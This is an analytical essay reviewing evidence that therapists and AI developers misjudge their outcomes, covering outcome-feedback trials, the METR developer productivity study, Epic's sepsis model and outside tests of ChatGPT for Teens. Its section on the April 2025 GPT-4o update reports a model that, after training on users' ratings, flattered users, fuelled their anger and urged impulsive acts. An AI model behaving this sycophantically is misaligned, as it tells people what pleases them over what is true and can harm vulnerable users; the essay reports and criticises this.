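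The ratings mostly followed how ill patients were when they left, rather than how much they had changed. Suppose that between arrival and departure, one patient's depression score rises from 9 to 15 out of 27, while another's falls from 25 to 15. A clinician who judges by the last day would give both the same rating, although the first patient became much worse and the second much better.

The researchers didn't know how carefully the clinicians filled in the forms, or how much experience they had with the scales. A busy doctor may tick "improved" at discharge without much thought. Clinicians may also have considered things that a symptom questionnaire leaves out, such as whether a patient could cope at home. The 2% therefore reflects only what clinicians recorded, and they may have recognised more.

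Each study has a different flaw that could make therapists look worse than they are. The yes-or-no forecast can't explain the missing case notes, and careless discharge forms can't explain why therapists in the American contest judged clients to be improving when their symptoms had increased. Practitioners therefore probably miss deterioration often, but it's uncertain whether they miss half of the cases or nearly all of them.

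The research base is also small. Huth et al. (2026), in *Routine outcome monitoring within child and adolescent outpatient psychotherapy*, still rely on three studies, Hannan, Kaiser and Walfish, for the claim that therapists misjudge their results. Lambert, who sells an outcome questionnaire, co-wrote two of them, and all three concern mental health care. Extending the claim to surgeons or family doctors requires Davis's evidence about skill, which is less direct.

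### Why practitioners misjudge

Therapists may misjudge their outcomes because they seldom find out what happens after the last session, so a mistaken belief can last for decades. This would explain why the experienced professionals in Hannan's study did no better than the trainees. Missing feedback can't be the only cause, though. Walfish and colleagues cite a study of 92 engineers at General Electric, who presumably could see whether their work functioned but still placed themselves at the 78th percentile on average. Only two placed themselves below the 50th.

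Motivation may explain some of the rest. Walfish and colleagues suggest that a flattering view of their results may help therapists keep going and ease the feeling of having failed a client when the next one is already waiting. Parker and Waller similarly describe therapists paying more attention to successes because failures conflict with their self-image, and consider conscious exaggeration possible but less likely. Kaiser and colleagues also favour "a bias toward positive treatment outcomes" as an explanation, as quoted by Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry.

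Therapists don't seem to need this optimism to work well. Constantino and colleagues found that patients did better with therapists who underestimated themselves, especially when the patients started with severe problems. In the 2019 comparison of therapists' and patients' ratings, patients whose therapists gave more cautious ratings also improved more. Modest therapists may be quicker to notice trouble. But a therapist with excellent results has more room to underestimate them, and Constantino and colleagues could only partly correct for this.

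Parker and Waller found that conscientious, emotionally stable therapists were the most positive about their results. The seven least emotionally stable therapists in their survey believed that 23% of their clients recovered, compared with 56% among the most stable group. The lower estimate is closer to what Hansen and colleagues measured, so these seven may have judged their results more accurately. They may also have been less effective therapists, but seven people are too few to tell.

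Regression to the mean can mislead even a therapist who has no need to flatter herself. People tend to seek help when they feel unusually bad, and unusually bad scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Lambert's questionnaire has a three-week reliability of 0.84, so a group that first scores 30 points above the average would score about 25 points above it three weeks later (30 × 0.84 = 25.2), even without treatment. A therapist who sees this repeatedly may credit her own work for the improvement.

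She may also learn that bad weeks pass. This is usually true, so the belief is hard to give up, but it leads her to wait in the cases where the decline continues. This may partly explain why Hatfield's therapists wrote so little about their clients' worst sessions.

Dropout also distorts a therapist's impression of her results, because she mostly remembers the clients who stayed. Suppose 100 clients start therapy. Of the 75 who finish, 54 improve, and of the 25 who leave early, five improve. A therapist who judges by the clients who finished will estimate a success rate of 72%, when the true rate is 59%. She may even mistakenly assume that some clients left because they had recovered. This bias could explain part of the gap between therapists' estimates and Hansen's figures, since Lambert notes that patients in American routine care attend only about four sessions on average.

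Questionnaires also miss patients who stop attending, if patients fill them in only when they attend. More than 7,000 people came to Hatfield's counselling centre over the five years, but only 4,253 had two scores, so the centre could not use the scores to tell whether roughly four in ten clients had got better or worse.

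## Do AI developers misjudge how their systems perform?

A direct test would resemble Hannan's study of therapists. Researchers would ask a chatbot's developers what share of its users end up better or worse off, then measure how those users fare. Such comparisons are rare even for the simpler question of whether AI saves people time. The research organisation METR (2026) knew of only one study that had collected both estimates and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. Those people took part as users of AI tools, not as makers of them.

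Other evidence comes from comparing what a developer expected or advertised with what happened later or what outsiders found. Most of it concerns the systems' outputs rather than the outcomes of using them.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the days after the withdrawal, and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

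The fault arose in training, during which OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

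Before release, OpenAI's tests on prepared prompts, including tests of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In the live comparison, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, was not yet part of the release process.

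OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to act on favourable numbers or on its experts' vague unease. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

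OpenAI then promised to block releases over behavioural faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence was an expert's impression and the live comparison looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, consider letting volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The shorter account adds a plan to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but satisfaction is still a rating of the product, and users can be satisfied while they are getting worse, as June was with her therapy.

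Statistics are likely to be more accurate than an expert's impression only if they measure the right thing. In Hannan's study, a statistical rule based on patients' reports about their own lives identified failing cases that therapists missed. At OpenAI, the experts' impressions were more accurate than the statistics, which came from a live comparison that recorded whether people liked the replies.

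The experts' warning is also hard to assess. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and neither account gives the testers' opinion of the others. If they had found every update slightly off, OpenAI could have learned very little from their unease about this one. OpenAI also wrote both accounts under heavy criticism, although its admission that it overruled its testers is fairly believable because it goes against the company's interest.

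This is good evidence that a developer with many checks can misjudge its own model. It is weaker evidence about outcomes for users, because OpenAI doesn't estimate how many of its 500 million weekly users the update harmed, or say what it had expected the update to do for them.

### Programmers who thought AI had sped them up

METR was referring to its own study. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to work on large software projects they knew well. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random, with even odds, whether the programmer could use AI for each task. The 246 tasks took about two hours on average, and METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

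The programmers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

The researchers calculated the slowdown from the programmers' own logs of their working times, and checked some of them against screen recordings. The programmers did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. They had recorded the evidence that contradicted them, but nobody had yet compared the two sets of tasks. Hatfield's therapists were in a similar position when they didn't score their clients' questionnaires until after the session.

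The programmers had some idea of where AI helped but were wrong about its average effect. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. The usual problem in therapy is different, since a practitioner may be right about the average and still not know which cases are failing.

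Becker and colleagues also asked 54 machine-learning experts, some at leading AI companies and the rest at universities, to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. On average they predicted a time saving of 38%, so they were even less accurate than the programmers. But 34 economics experts predicted almost the same saving, 39%, which suggests that pride in their own field didn't mislead the machine-learning experts. The study doesn't report the company employees' predictions separately, so we can't tell whether they were more optimistic than the academics.

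The slowdown finding itself is out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new ones took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals for the change in time of −38% to +9% for returning programmers and −15% to +9% for new ones.

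METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because some AI enthusiasts refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove more people away.

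Even before these results, METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than the slowdown. That seems right, though the evidence for it still comes mainly from 16 people. Better tools could since have made their optimistic estimates accurate, and finding out would require measuring again.

METR's survey of 349 technical workers, carried out between February and April 2026, gives some reason to doubt workers' estimates of how much AI helps them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR put the question. Both answers could be correct, since a researcher might use AI to build a data display in an hour instead of two days and then hardly use it. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value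 of any group.

METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. It had no measured results to compare with the answers of most of the others.

Anthropic has run similar surveys of its own employees. These come closer to showing how developers judge their own system, because the respondents use Anthropic's model, Claude, and work for the company that makes it. METR guesses that these employees overestimate the benefit, because they may count time saved on tasks they would never have done without AI. METR wants to repeat its own survey inside the major AI companies, which could test this guess. Even then, employees would be estimating the effect on their own work, and a programmer who misjudges her own speed may be better or worse at judging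 how a chatbot affects a lonely user.

### Epic's sepsis model

The American company Epic Systems sells hospitals patient-record software, along with models that use those records to predict which patients are in danger. One model predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is much simpler than a chatbot, but outsiders can check the developer's performance figure using the same measure, which is rarely possible with chatbots.

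That measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis developed, or 67%. It raised alarms in 6,971 stays, and only 843 of these, about one in eight, were sepsis cases.

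The difference came largely from how Epic and the Michigan team defined a case. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also timed the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics, so a case that every clinician overlooked might never count against the model. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored any warning that came after a clinician had acted.

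Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole gap to self-flattery. But a hospital buys such a model to detect sepsis that its doctors have not yet noticed, and Epic's definition was a poor test of that.

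Later research confirmed the low figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gathered 22 outside studies of Epic's models. The studies allow a comparison for six of the models.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
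| Death, for end-of-life planning | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

Epic's figure is higher in all six rows, which would happen once in 64 times if the differences were random and independent. This could be because Epic trains its models on a few hospitals, and such models tend to do worse on other hospitals' patients, even if nobody misjudged them. Three of the six gaps are also small, and results varied widely between sites. The sepsis model's scores, for example, ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The table is therefore better evidence that buyers should discount a developer's figures than that the developer deceives itself.

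Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022 that addressed several of the criticisms and can be adjusted to each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The revised model scored between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported, and did better than the old version at every site. So a developer's figures can be accurate, at least when each hospital adjusts the model first.

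The revised model still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

The model's measured performance still depends on which definition of sepsis is used. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised model on 198,494 hospital visits and scored the same predictions against three established definitions. The scores were 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A developer free to pick the definition afterwards could raise the reported score by up to 0.09 without improving the model.

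All these figures measure the quality of a prediction, which is an output. The outcome is whether patients survive more often because the hospital has the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure that, and a good AUROC doesn't establish it, because a correct warning doesn't help a patient whose doctor has already started treatment.

### Outside tests of ChatGPT for Teens

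The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran the same prompts before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched, so it could see what the new safeguards had changed.

Besides the missing parental alerts, the institute found that ChatGPT failed to refer users to outside help in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute's testers thought it should have. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. It gets some of its funding from the AI industry, including companies whose products it tests, but says that it alone controls its results.

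According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI disputes much of this and says that many of the alert tests took place before the parent's and teenager's accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that the system responds to accumulated history rather than to the seriousness of a message. But those accounts had also had plenty of time to link, so the result fits both explanations. A tester could distinguish between the explanations by linking a new account, waiting three days and only then mentioning suicide.

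On crisis referrals, OpenAI replied that its own larger dataset showed an increase in the hotline information displayed to under-18s during the period. Both sides could be right. Suppose 1,000 conversations a day called for a referral, and ChatGPT used to provide one in 600 of those conversations but now does so in 740. Referrals would have risen by 23%, but ChatGPT would still miss 26% of the cases. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would need to estimate how many conversations called for a referral, which requires someone to judge whether the conversations without a referral needed one.

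In part of the dispute, OpenAI knew how its product behaved but disagreed with the institute about how it should behave. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats open in a mode that gives hints instead of answers. The institute counted it as a failure that teenagers can easily leave this mode, but OpenAI says it made the feature flexible on purpose, after consulting teenagers and education experts.

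Inferring what a company believes from what it advertises is also risky. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, told Fried that the August launch felt more like marketing than engineering. If so, OpenAI's engineers may have known about the gaps all along. A therapist who reports in an anonymous survey that 77% of her clients improve probably believes it, but companies write product announcements to persuade people.

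Developers can also be wrong about their own tests. In September 2026, Anthropic described cybersecurity tests that people had wrongly believed were cut off from the internet.

### Bias, ignorance and decisions

A product can turn out worse than its developer said for several reasons, and these call for different remedies. The developer may hold a biased belief, reading mixed evidence too favourably. It may lack information because nobody has measured what went wrong. Or it may have a warning and decide to release the product anyway.

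METR's programmers show the clearest bias, since they worked with the tools for hours and still got the direction of the effect wrong. At OpenAI, missing information explains more of the misjudgment. The company had no sycophancy test, and it later admitted that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The experts' warning was vague, so going ahead was not reckless given what OpenAI knew, but the company had at least one reason to wait. Some bias may have led it to trust the favorable results of a live test over a few testers' impressions, but the published accounts can't establish that, because a neutral manager might have made the same choice.

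For Epic's first sepsis model, the missing information was how it performed at other hospitals and on cases clinicians had not recognised. The hospitals could have found this out too, but Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without first validating them on their own patients. The published research does not show whether Epic's staff privately expected the model to do as well elsewhere.

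Measuring users' outcomes would directly address the lack of information. It would help with biased belief only if the results were too clear for a hopeful developer to explain away. It would help least when a developer decides to go ahead despite a warning, because the developer could disregard the results too.

### Where the comparison with therapists fails

A therapist usually judges a case alone, so nobody in the room disagrees if she is too hopeful. An AI developer has teams, and at OpenAI some people did notice that something was wrong. But a large organisation can fail to use what some of its staff know, a problem a lone therapist doesn't have. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance while the people responsible for releases had no test for it.

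Developers also have records and can run experiments. OpenAI found and reversed its mistake in less than a week, whereas a therapist may hold a false belief about her results for her whole career. But that speed depended on the fault being flattery, which users and staff could recognise immediately in individual replies. If the harm had been a slow one, such as growing isolation, the records might even have looked encouraging, since isolated people may chat more.

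Money affects both professions, since a therapist in private practice loses income when a client leaves, but a company's incentives can influence what it measures for all its users at once. If revenue grows when people enjoy a chatbot and keep returning, a flattering model would score well on the measures that are good for business. The company could then overrate its model without anyone lying or being especially optimistic. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions commercial pressure as a reason for releasing the update, so the episode doesn't show how much it mattered.

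The greatest difference between therapists and AI developers may be how close they are to the people they serve. A therapist sees her client every week and can ask how she is. Most people who build a chatbot never meet its users, who may reach it through another company's product. A therapist's closeness can also mislead her, because she wants the client in front of her to be getting better, and developers are less exposed to that temptation.

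Personal impressions are almost useless for detecting rare harms in a widely used system. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a service with 500 million users would harm 50,000 people. An employee who knew 200 users would have only about a 2% chance of knowing anyone who was harmed (1 − 0.9999^200 ≈ 0.02). Even an unbiased employee could therefore honestly report that every user she knew was fine.

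The same numbers would make the missing study practical. Before a release, the staff who built the new version could write down the share of its users they expected to be worse off three months later. Staff at a rival company could make the same forecast from the same information, and an outside body could then survey a random sample of the users. If both groups were equally over-optimistic, such outcomes would probably be hard to predict. If the builders' forecasts were less accurate than their rivals' and erred in the builders' favour, that would be good evidence of self-assessment bias.

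## Does feedback improve outcomes, and most for failing cases?

Progress feedback probably helps patients a little on average. It is less certain that feedback helps failing cases most, or that it prevents many patients from deteriorating. Lambert's group concluded that feedback could halve the number who get worse, but the largest review since then found a difference of about eight in every 1,000 patients.

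### The claim that feedback halves deterioration

Lambert's group published six trials of OQ-45 feedback between 2001 and 2008, five at a university counselling centre and one at a hospital outpatient clinic. Within each trial, therapists treated patients in every arm, so differences in their skill are unlikely to explain the results. *Enhancing Treatment Outcome of Patients at Risk of Treatment Failure* (Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart, 2010) pooled the records of all 6,151 patients.

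One analysis included all patients, using the last available score for those who had left. The other included patients in the feedback groups only if they had stayed long enough for feedback to have an effect, usually at least five sessions. The table shows the share of not-on-track patients who deteriorated.

| Feedback | Everyone counted | Early leavers removed from the feedback groups |
|---|---|---|
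| None | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| To the therapist | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| To the therapist and the patient | 15.8% | 14.7% |
| With clinical support tools | 11.3% | 5.5% |

Lambert and Shimokawa (2011), in *Collecting Client Feedback*, drew on the second analysis when they wrote that such systems can halve the number of patients who deteriorate. But in that analysis, the researchers removed early leavers only from the groups with feedback, which is why the figure for the group without feedback is the same in both columns. People who quit soon after an alarm tend to have a bad last score, so removing them makes a group look better. Of the 164 patients removed from the group where only the therapist received feedback, 34 had deteriorated (21%), compared with 9% of those who stayed.

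The first analysis is fairer and still shows a large benefit for patients who were not on track. Among them, deterioration fell by about a third with feedback alone and by 44% with clinical support tools. Across all 6,151 patients, however, 6.1% deteriorated without feedback and 4.7% with some form of it, or 14 fewer per 1,000. Even this comparison is rough, because the last two trials had no group without feedback, which the counselling centre had by then adopted as standard care.

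When both patients and therapists saw the results, more patients improved than when only therapists saw them (39% against 31%), but slightly more also deteriorated. Both differences could be due to chance. Lambert and Shimokawa suggest that seeing the results may have helped some patients but failed to protect others, or even made them worse.

The early trials of Partners for Change also looked impressive. Lambert and Shimokawa pooled three of them and found an effect of 0.48, with 3.5 times the odds of reliable improvement. Two of the three were small American trials that left many enrolled clients out of their final analyses, including one that began with 131 clients and analysed 74.

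The third trial, by Anker and colleagues (2009), followed Norwegian couples in therapy. It is more persuasive because it measured something besides questionnaire scores. Six months after treatment, 18% of the couples in the feedback group had separated or divorced, compared with 34% of the others. But only 149 of the 205 couples answered the follow-up, and some had come to therapy hoping to end their relationship well.

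### Smaller effects in wider reviews

Later reviews included more trials by other researchers and mostly found smaller effects. *Routine use of patient reported outcome measures (PROMs) for improving treatment* (Kendrick, El-Gohary and colleagues, 2016) is a Cochrane review of the evidence on common mental disorders. According to de Jong and colleagues' 2024 review, it found an overall effect of 0.07 across 12 studies, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.16, so there may have been no benefit. For patients not on track, the effect was 0.22.

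Feedback also seemed to change how therapists divided their time. Barkham and colleagues, citing the same Cochrane review, report that with feedback, on-track patients had 0.69 fewer sessions and not-on-track patients had 0.73 more. A clinic might value this change even if average symptoms hardly changed. Kendrick and colleagues called for better trials, with follow-up beyond six months, measurement of possible harm, and assessors who do not know which patients received feedback.

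In an English trial, Delgadillo and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned therapists treating 2,233 patients with depression or anxiety to a feedback group or a control group. Patients in both groups regularly completed questionnaires, but only therapists in the feedback group were alerted when a patient was not on track. Among patients who were not on track, those in the feedback group finished treatment about one point lower on a 27-point depression scale than those in the control group, an effect size of 0.23.

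Since both groups already had the scores, this looks like good evidence for combining an alarm with a planned response, but the trial can't show what the alarm would have done alone. De Jong and colleagues note that the therapists with alerts had also learned to work out with their supervisors what was blocking a patient's progress.

*Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) is the most comprehensive meta-analysis so far, covering 58 studies and 21,699 patients. It found an average effect size of 0.15 on symptoms, which Barkham and colleagues describe as roughly an 8% advantage. If one patient were picked at random from each group, the patient with feedback would have the better result about 54% of the time and the worse result about 46%. The 8% is the difference between those two figures, not the number of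 additional patients in every 100 who recover.

For not-on-track patients, the average effect was 0.17, hardly more than for everyone. This surprised the researchers, because feedback theory and several earlier reviews had led them to expect a much larger benefit. The average conceals large differences between systems and between kinds of feedback:

| | Effect for all patients | Effect for patients not on track |
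|---|---|---|
| **System** | | |
| OQ-45 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Partners for Change | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Others | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| **What the therapist received** | | |
| Raw scores | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Scores and an expected course | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| The same, with clinical support tools | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The claim that feedback helps most in failing cases therefore seems true of Lambert's system but not of Partners for Change.

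The contrast between 0.36 and 0.04 looks like the strongest evidence that therapists need help responding to a score as well as the score itself. But the comparison is between six studies that used the tools and five that used raw scores, in different clinics and countries. Only studies of the OQ-45 system used the tools, so something else about those studies could explain the larger effect. The raw-score estimate is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.25.

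A better test compares patients whose therapists had the tools with patients in the same trials whose therapists had only feedback. Shimokawa and colleagues made this comparison for three trials and found that the tools added 0.16, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 0.33. In one of these trials, the therapists chose which patients would get the tools. The tools probably help, but by less than the gap between 0.36 and 0.04 suggests.

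### Eight fewer cases per 1,000

Twenty-six of the studies in the 2021 meta-analysis reported deterioration. On average, 5.4% of patients deteriorated without feedback and 4.6% with it. At those rates, a service would have to provide feedback for 125 patients to prevent one from deteriorating.

The true benefit could be larger than estimated, or absent. The pooled odds ratio for the control group relative to the feedback group was 1.16, with a confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.35, so the difference was not statistically significant. At a starting rate of 54 per 1,000, that interval covers anything from 13 fewer cases to about one more. In their discussion, De Jong and colleagues first report no effect on deterioration but later describe a small one.

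The result doesn't rule out that feedback prevents some deterioration, because deterioration is uncommon and a small reduction is hard to detect. A trial would need about 11,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the deterioration rate from 5.4% to 4.6%. No trial in the meta-analysis was close to that size.

Comparing different kinds of feedback also makes the case for clinical support tools less clear. An odds ratio above 1 means less deterioration with feedback than without. The ratio was 1.29 in studies with the tools and 1.36 in studies that gave therapists only the expected course. In studies with raw scores it was 0.81, which means slightly more deterioration with feedback, though chance could explain that. A clear standard for what counts as poor progress may therefore matter as much as the tools.

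### Reviews and trials since 2021

In *Process and Implementation Elements of Measurement Feedback Systems*, Rognstad, Engell and colleagues (2023) included only randomised trials and found an overall effect of 0.14, almost the same as de Jong and colleagues found. The table compares the results of all the reviews, including a 2018 review of the OQ-45 system by Lambert and two colleagues. The figure for not-on-track patients in the last row comes from an earlier analysis by Rognstad's team.

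| Review | Studies | Effect for all patients | Effect for patients not on track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shimokawa and colleagues, 2010 | 6 | Not reported | 0.28 |
| Kendrick and colleagues, 2016 | 12 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Lambert and colleagues, 2018 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| de Jong and colleagues, 2021 | 58 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Rognstad and colleagues, 2023 | 30 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Newer findings are similar. McAleavey, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy*, conclude that feedback has a small average benefit, and warn that many of the studies are small or of poor quality. The protocol for a new trial, *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* (2026), describes the same weaknesses in the research.

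Results from general practice are less encouraging. *Patient-reported outcome measures for monitoring primary care patients with depression (PROMDEP)*, the protocol for a British trial, describes a pilot with 47 adults. Patients who completed questionnaires were less depressed than the others after 12 weeks, but not after 26 weeks, when they were also less satisfied with their care. In interviews, patients said they were disappointed when doctors did not use the scores to guide treatment, and some doctors wanted more advice on how to respond to the scores. The full PROMDEP trial (2024) had 529 patients and found no significant difference in depression after 12 weeks, though quality of life was slightly better in the questionnaire group after 26 weeks.

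### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of studies. For not-on-track patients, Lambert's 2018 review got 0.33, while de Jong and colleagues got 0.17 from a broader collection of studies. When de Jong and colleagues applied their own statistical method to Lambert's studies, they got 0.36, so the method does not explain their lower figure.

The average effect was 0.21 in trials co-authored by a developer of the feedback system and 0.12 in other trials. This difference was not significant across all patients, but de Jong and colleagues found evidence of developer bias among not-on-track patients. Developers may also train therapists better and choose clinics that suit their system, so a larger effect in their trials could be partly real.

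Many trials also use the same questionnaire to give feedback and to judge whether feedback worked. Patients who have discussed their scores with a therapist every week may give the answers they think the therapist hopes for. The average effect was 0.19 in studies that relied on the feedback questionnaire and 0.08 in those with an independent measure. In studies of Partners for Change, the effect was 0.35 on the system's own outcome scale and 0.15 on other questionnaires. Differences between clinics can't easily explain that gap, because the same studies used both kinds of measure. The system's scale may be more sensitive to change, but the independent measures are better evidence of how patients' lives changed.

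Studies also define "not on track" differently. In Lambert's trials, between 11% and 33% of patients met the definition. In the early Partners for Change trials, between 36% and 75% did, partly because the Norwegian trial counted any couple whose progress was below the midpoint of what was expected. Such a broad group includes many people who would recover anyway, so there are fewer failures for feedback to prevent.

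Patients enter the at-risk group only after treatment has begun, which creates a further problem for studying it. By the third session of the Norwegian trial, 54% of couples with feedback were at risk, against 75% without it. If feedback had already helped the easier cases improve, the couples still at risk in the feedback group would be harder to help than those in the control group, and comparing the two would understate the benefit. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable at the start, but it doesn't guarantee that subgroups selected later are comparable.

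Most trials are also too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. The median study in the 2021 meta-analysis had 184 patients. With 92 in each group, it would have about a 17% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.15, and it would need about 700 in each group for an 80% chance. A small trial that finds no benefit is therefore weak evidence against feedback, and one that finds a large benefit has probably overestimated it. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy summarises a review in which two-thirds of 24 studies favoured feedback, but that count is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

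Finally, many clinics now measure outcomes routinely, so patients in control groups may receive a lighter form of the feedback being tested. This could help explain why effects have shrunk by about 0.02 a year since 2001. Reported benefits are also about twice as large in American studies as in studies elsewhere (0.23 against 0.11). De Jong and colleagues tested many such differences without correcting for the number of tests, so some of those they found are probably due to chance.

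### Clinicians who do not use the feedback

Some trials find little benefit because many therapists ignore the feedback. In a Dutch trial with 413 outpatients, de Jong and colleagues (2012) gave therapists their patients' OQ-45 scores. The feedback had no significant benefit overall, and only about half of the therapists said they used it. Among patients not on track, those whose therapists used the feedback did benefit.

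This explanation for the disappointing overall result is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison because therapists chose whether to use the scores, and those who did may have been more attentive in other ways. Rognstad and colleagues also report a conflicting result from the same trial: with feedback, patients improved more slowly if their therapists had said they were committed to using it.

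Other trials suggest that the benefit of feedback depends on how much clinicians use it. Bickman and colleagues (2016) tested feedback in youth services at two sites and found no effect at the one where staff failed to put the system into practice. Patients also improved more when their clinicians used the feedback more often. In a four-year Norwegian trial, Brattland and colleagues (2018) found that the benefit grew as the trial went on, perhaps because the clinic kept training and supervising its therapists.

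Therapists also use feedback more in some places than others. Where trials measured use, Rognstad and colleagues found that a third to a half of therapists often did not engage with the feedback. But 12 of the 39 trials they reviewed didn't report on use, and another nine had no procedure for checking it. When a trial doesn't record whether therapists opened the reports, we can't tell whether the feedback was unhelpful or they just didn't read it.

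Rognstad and colleagues also looked for features that made feedback work better, such as easy access to the data, therapists who had volunteered, and advice on what to do. None of these predicted the size of the effect. Features meant to prompt action, including warning signals and support tools, were associated with slightly smaller benefits, although this could be due to chance.

This is the best evidence against the idea that feedback fails only because nobody acts on it. It is not decisive, because the researchers could record only whether a feature such as support tools was present, not whether therapists used it, and many trials described their procedures poorly. Center for Psychotherapy Research's *How measuring progress during therapy changes the work of therapists* (2025) summarises an analysis of 47 qualitative studies that also found the benefits depend on how therapists bring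 the measurements into sessions.

### When feedback may do harm

Feedback may harm some patients, particularly those with severe problems. Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano (2018) tested several kinds of feedback with 547 outpatients in Chile, without clinical support tools. Van Oenen and colleagues (2016) tested Partners for Change with 370 patients at a Dutch psychiatric emergency centre. Barkham and colleagues cite both trials as evidence that feedback can harm severely ill patients when it is discouraging and nobody offers help in responding to it. A person in crisis may see a graph of falling scores as proof that treatment is hopeless.

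When patients and their therapists both received feedback in a Dutch trial in inpatient and day clinics, patients with a group of personality disorders that includes borderline personality disorder had more distress during the first six months than patients whose personality disorders mainly involve anxiety. The difference had disappeared by nine months. This subgroup finding needs confirming, but it is a reason to test feedback on vulnerable people before giving it to everyone.

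### Audit and feedback in medicine

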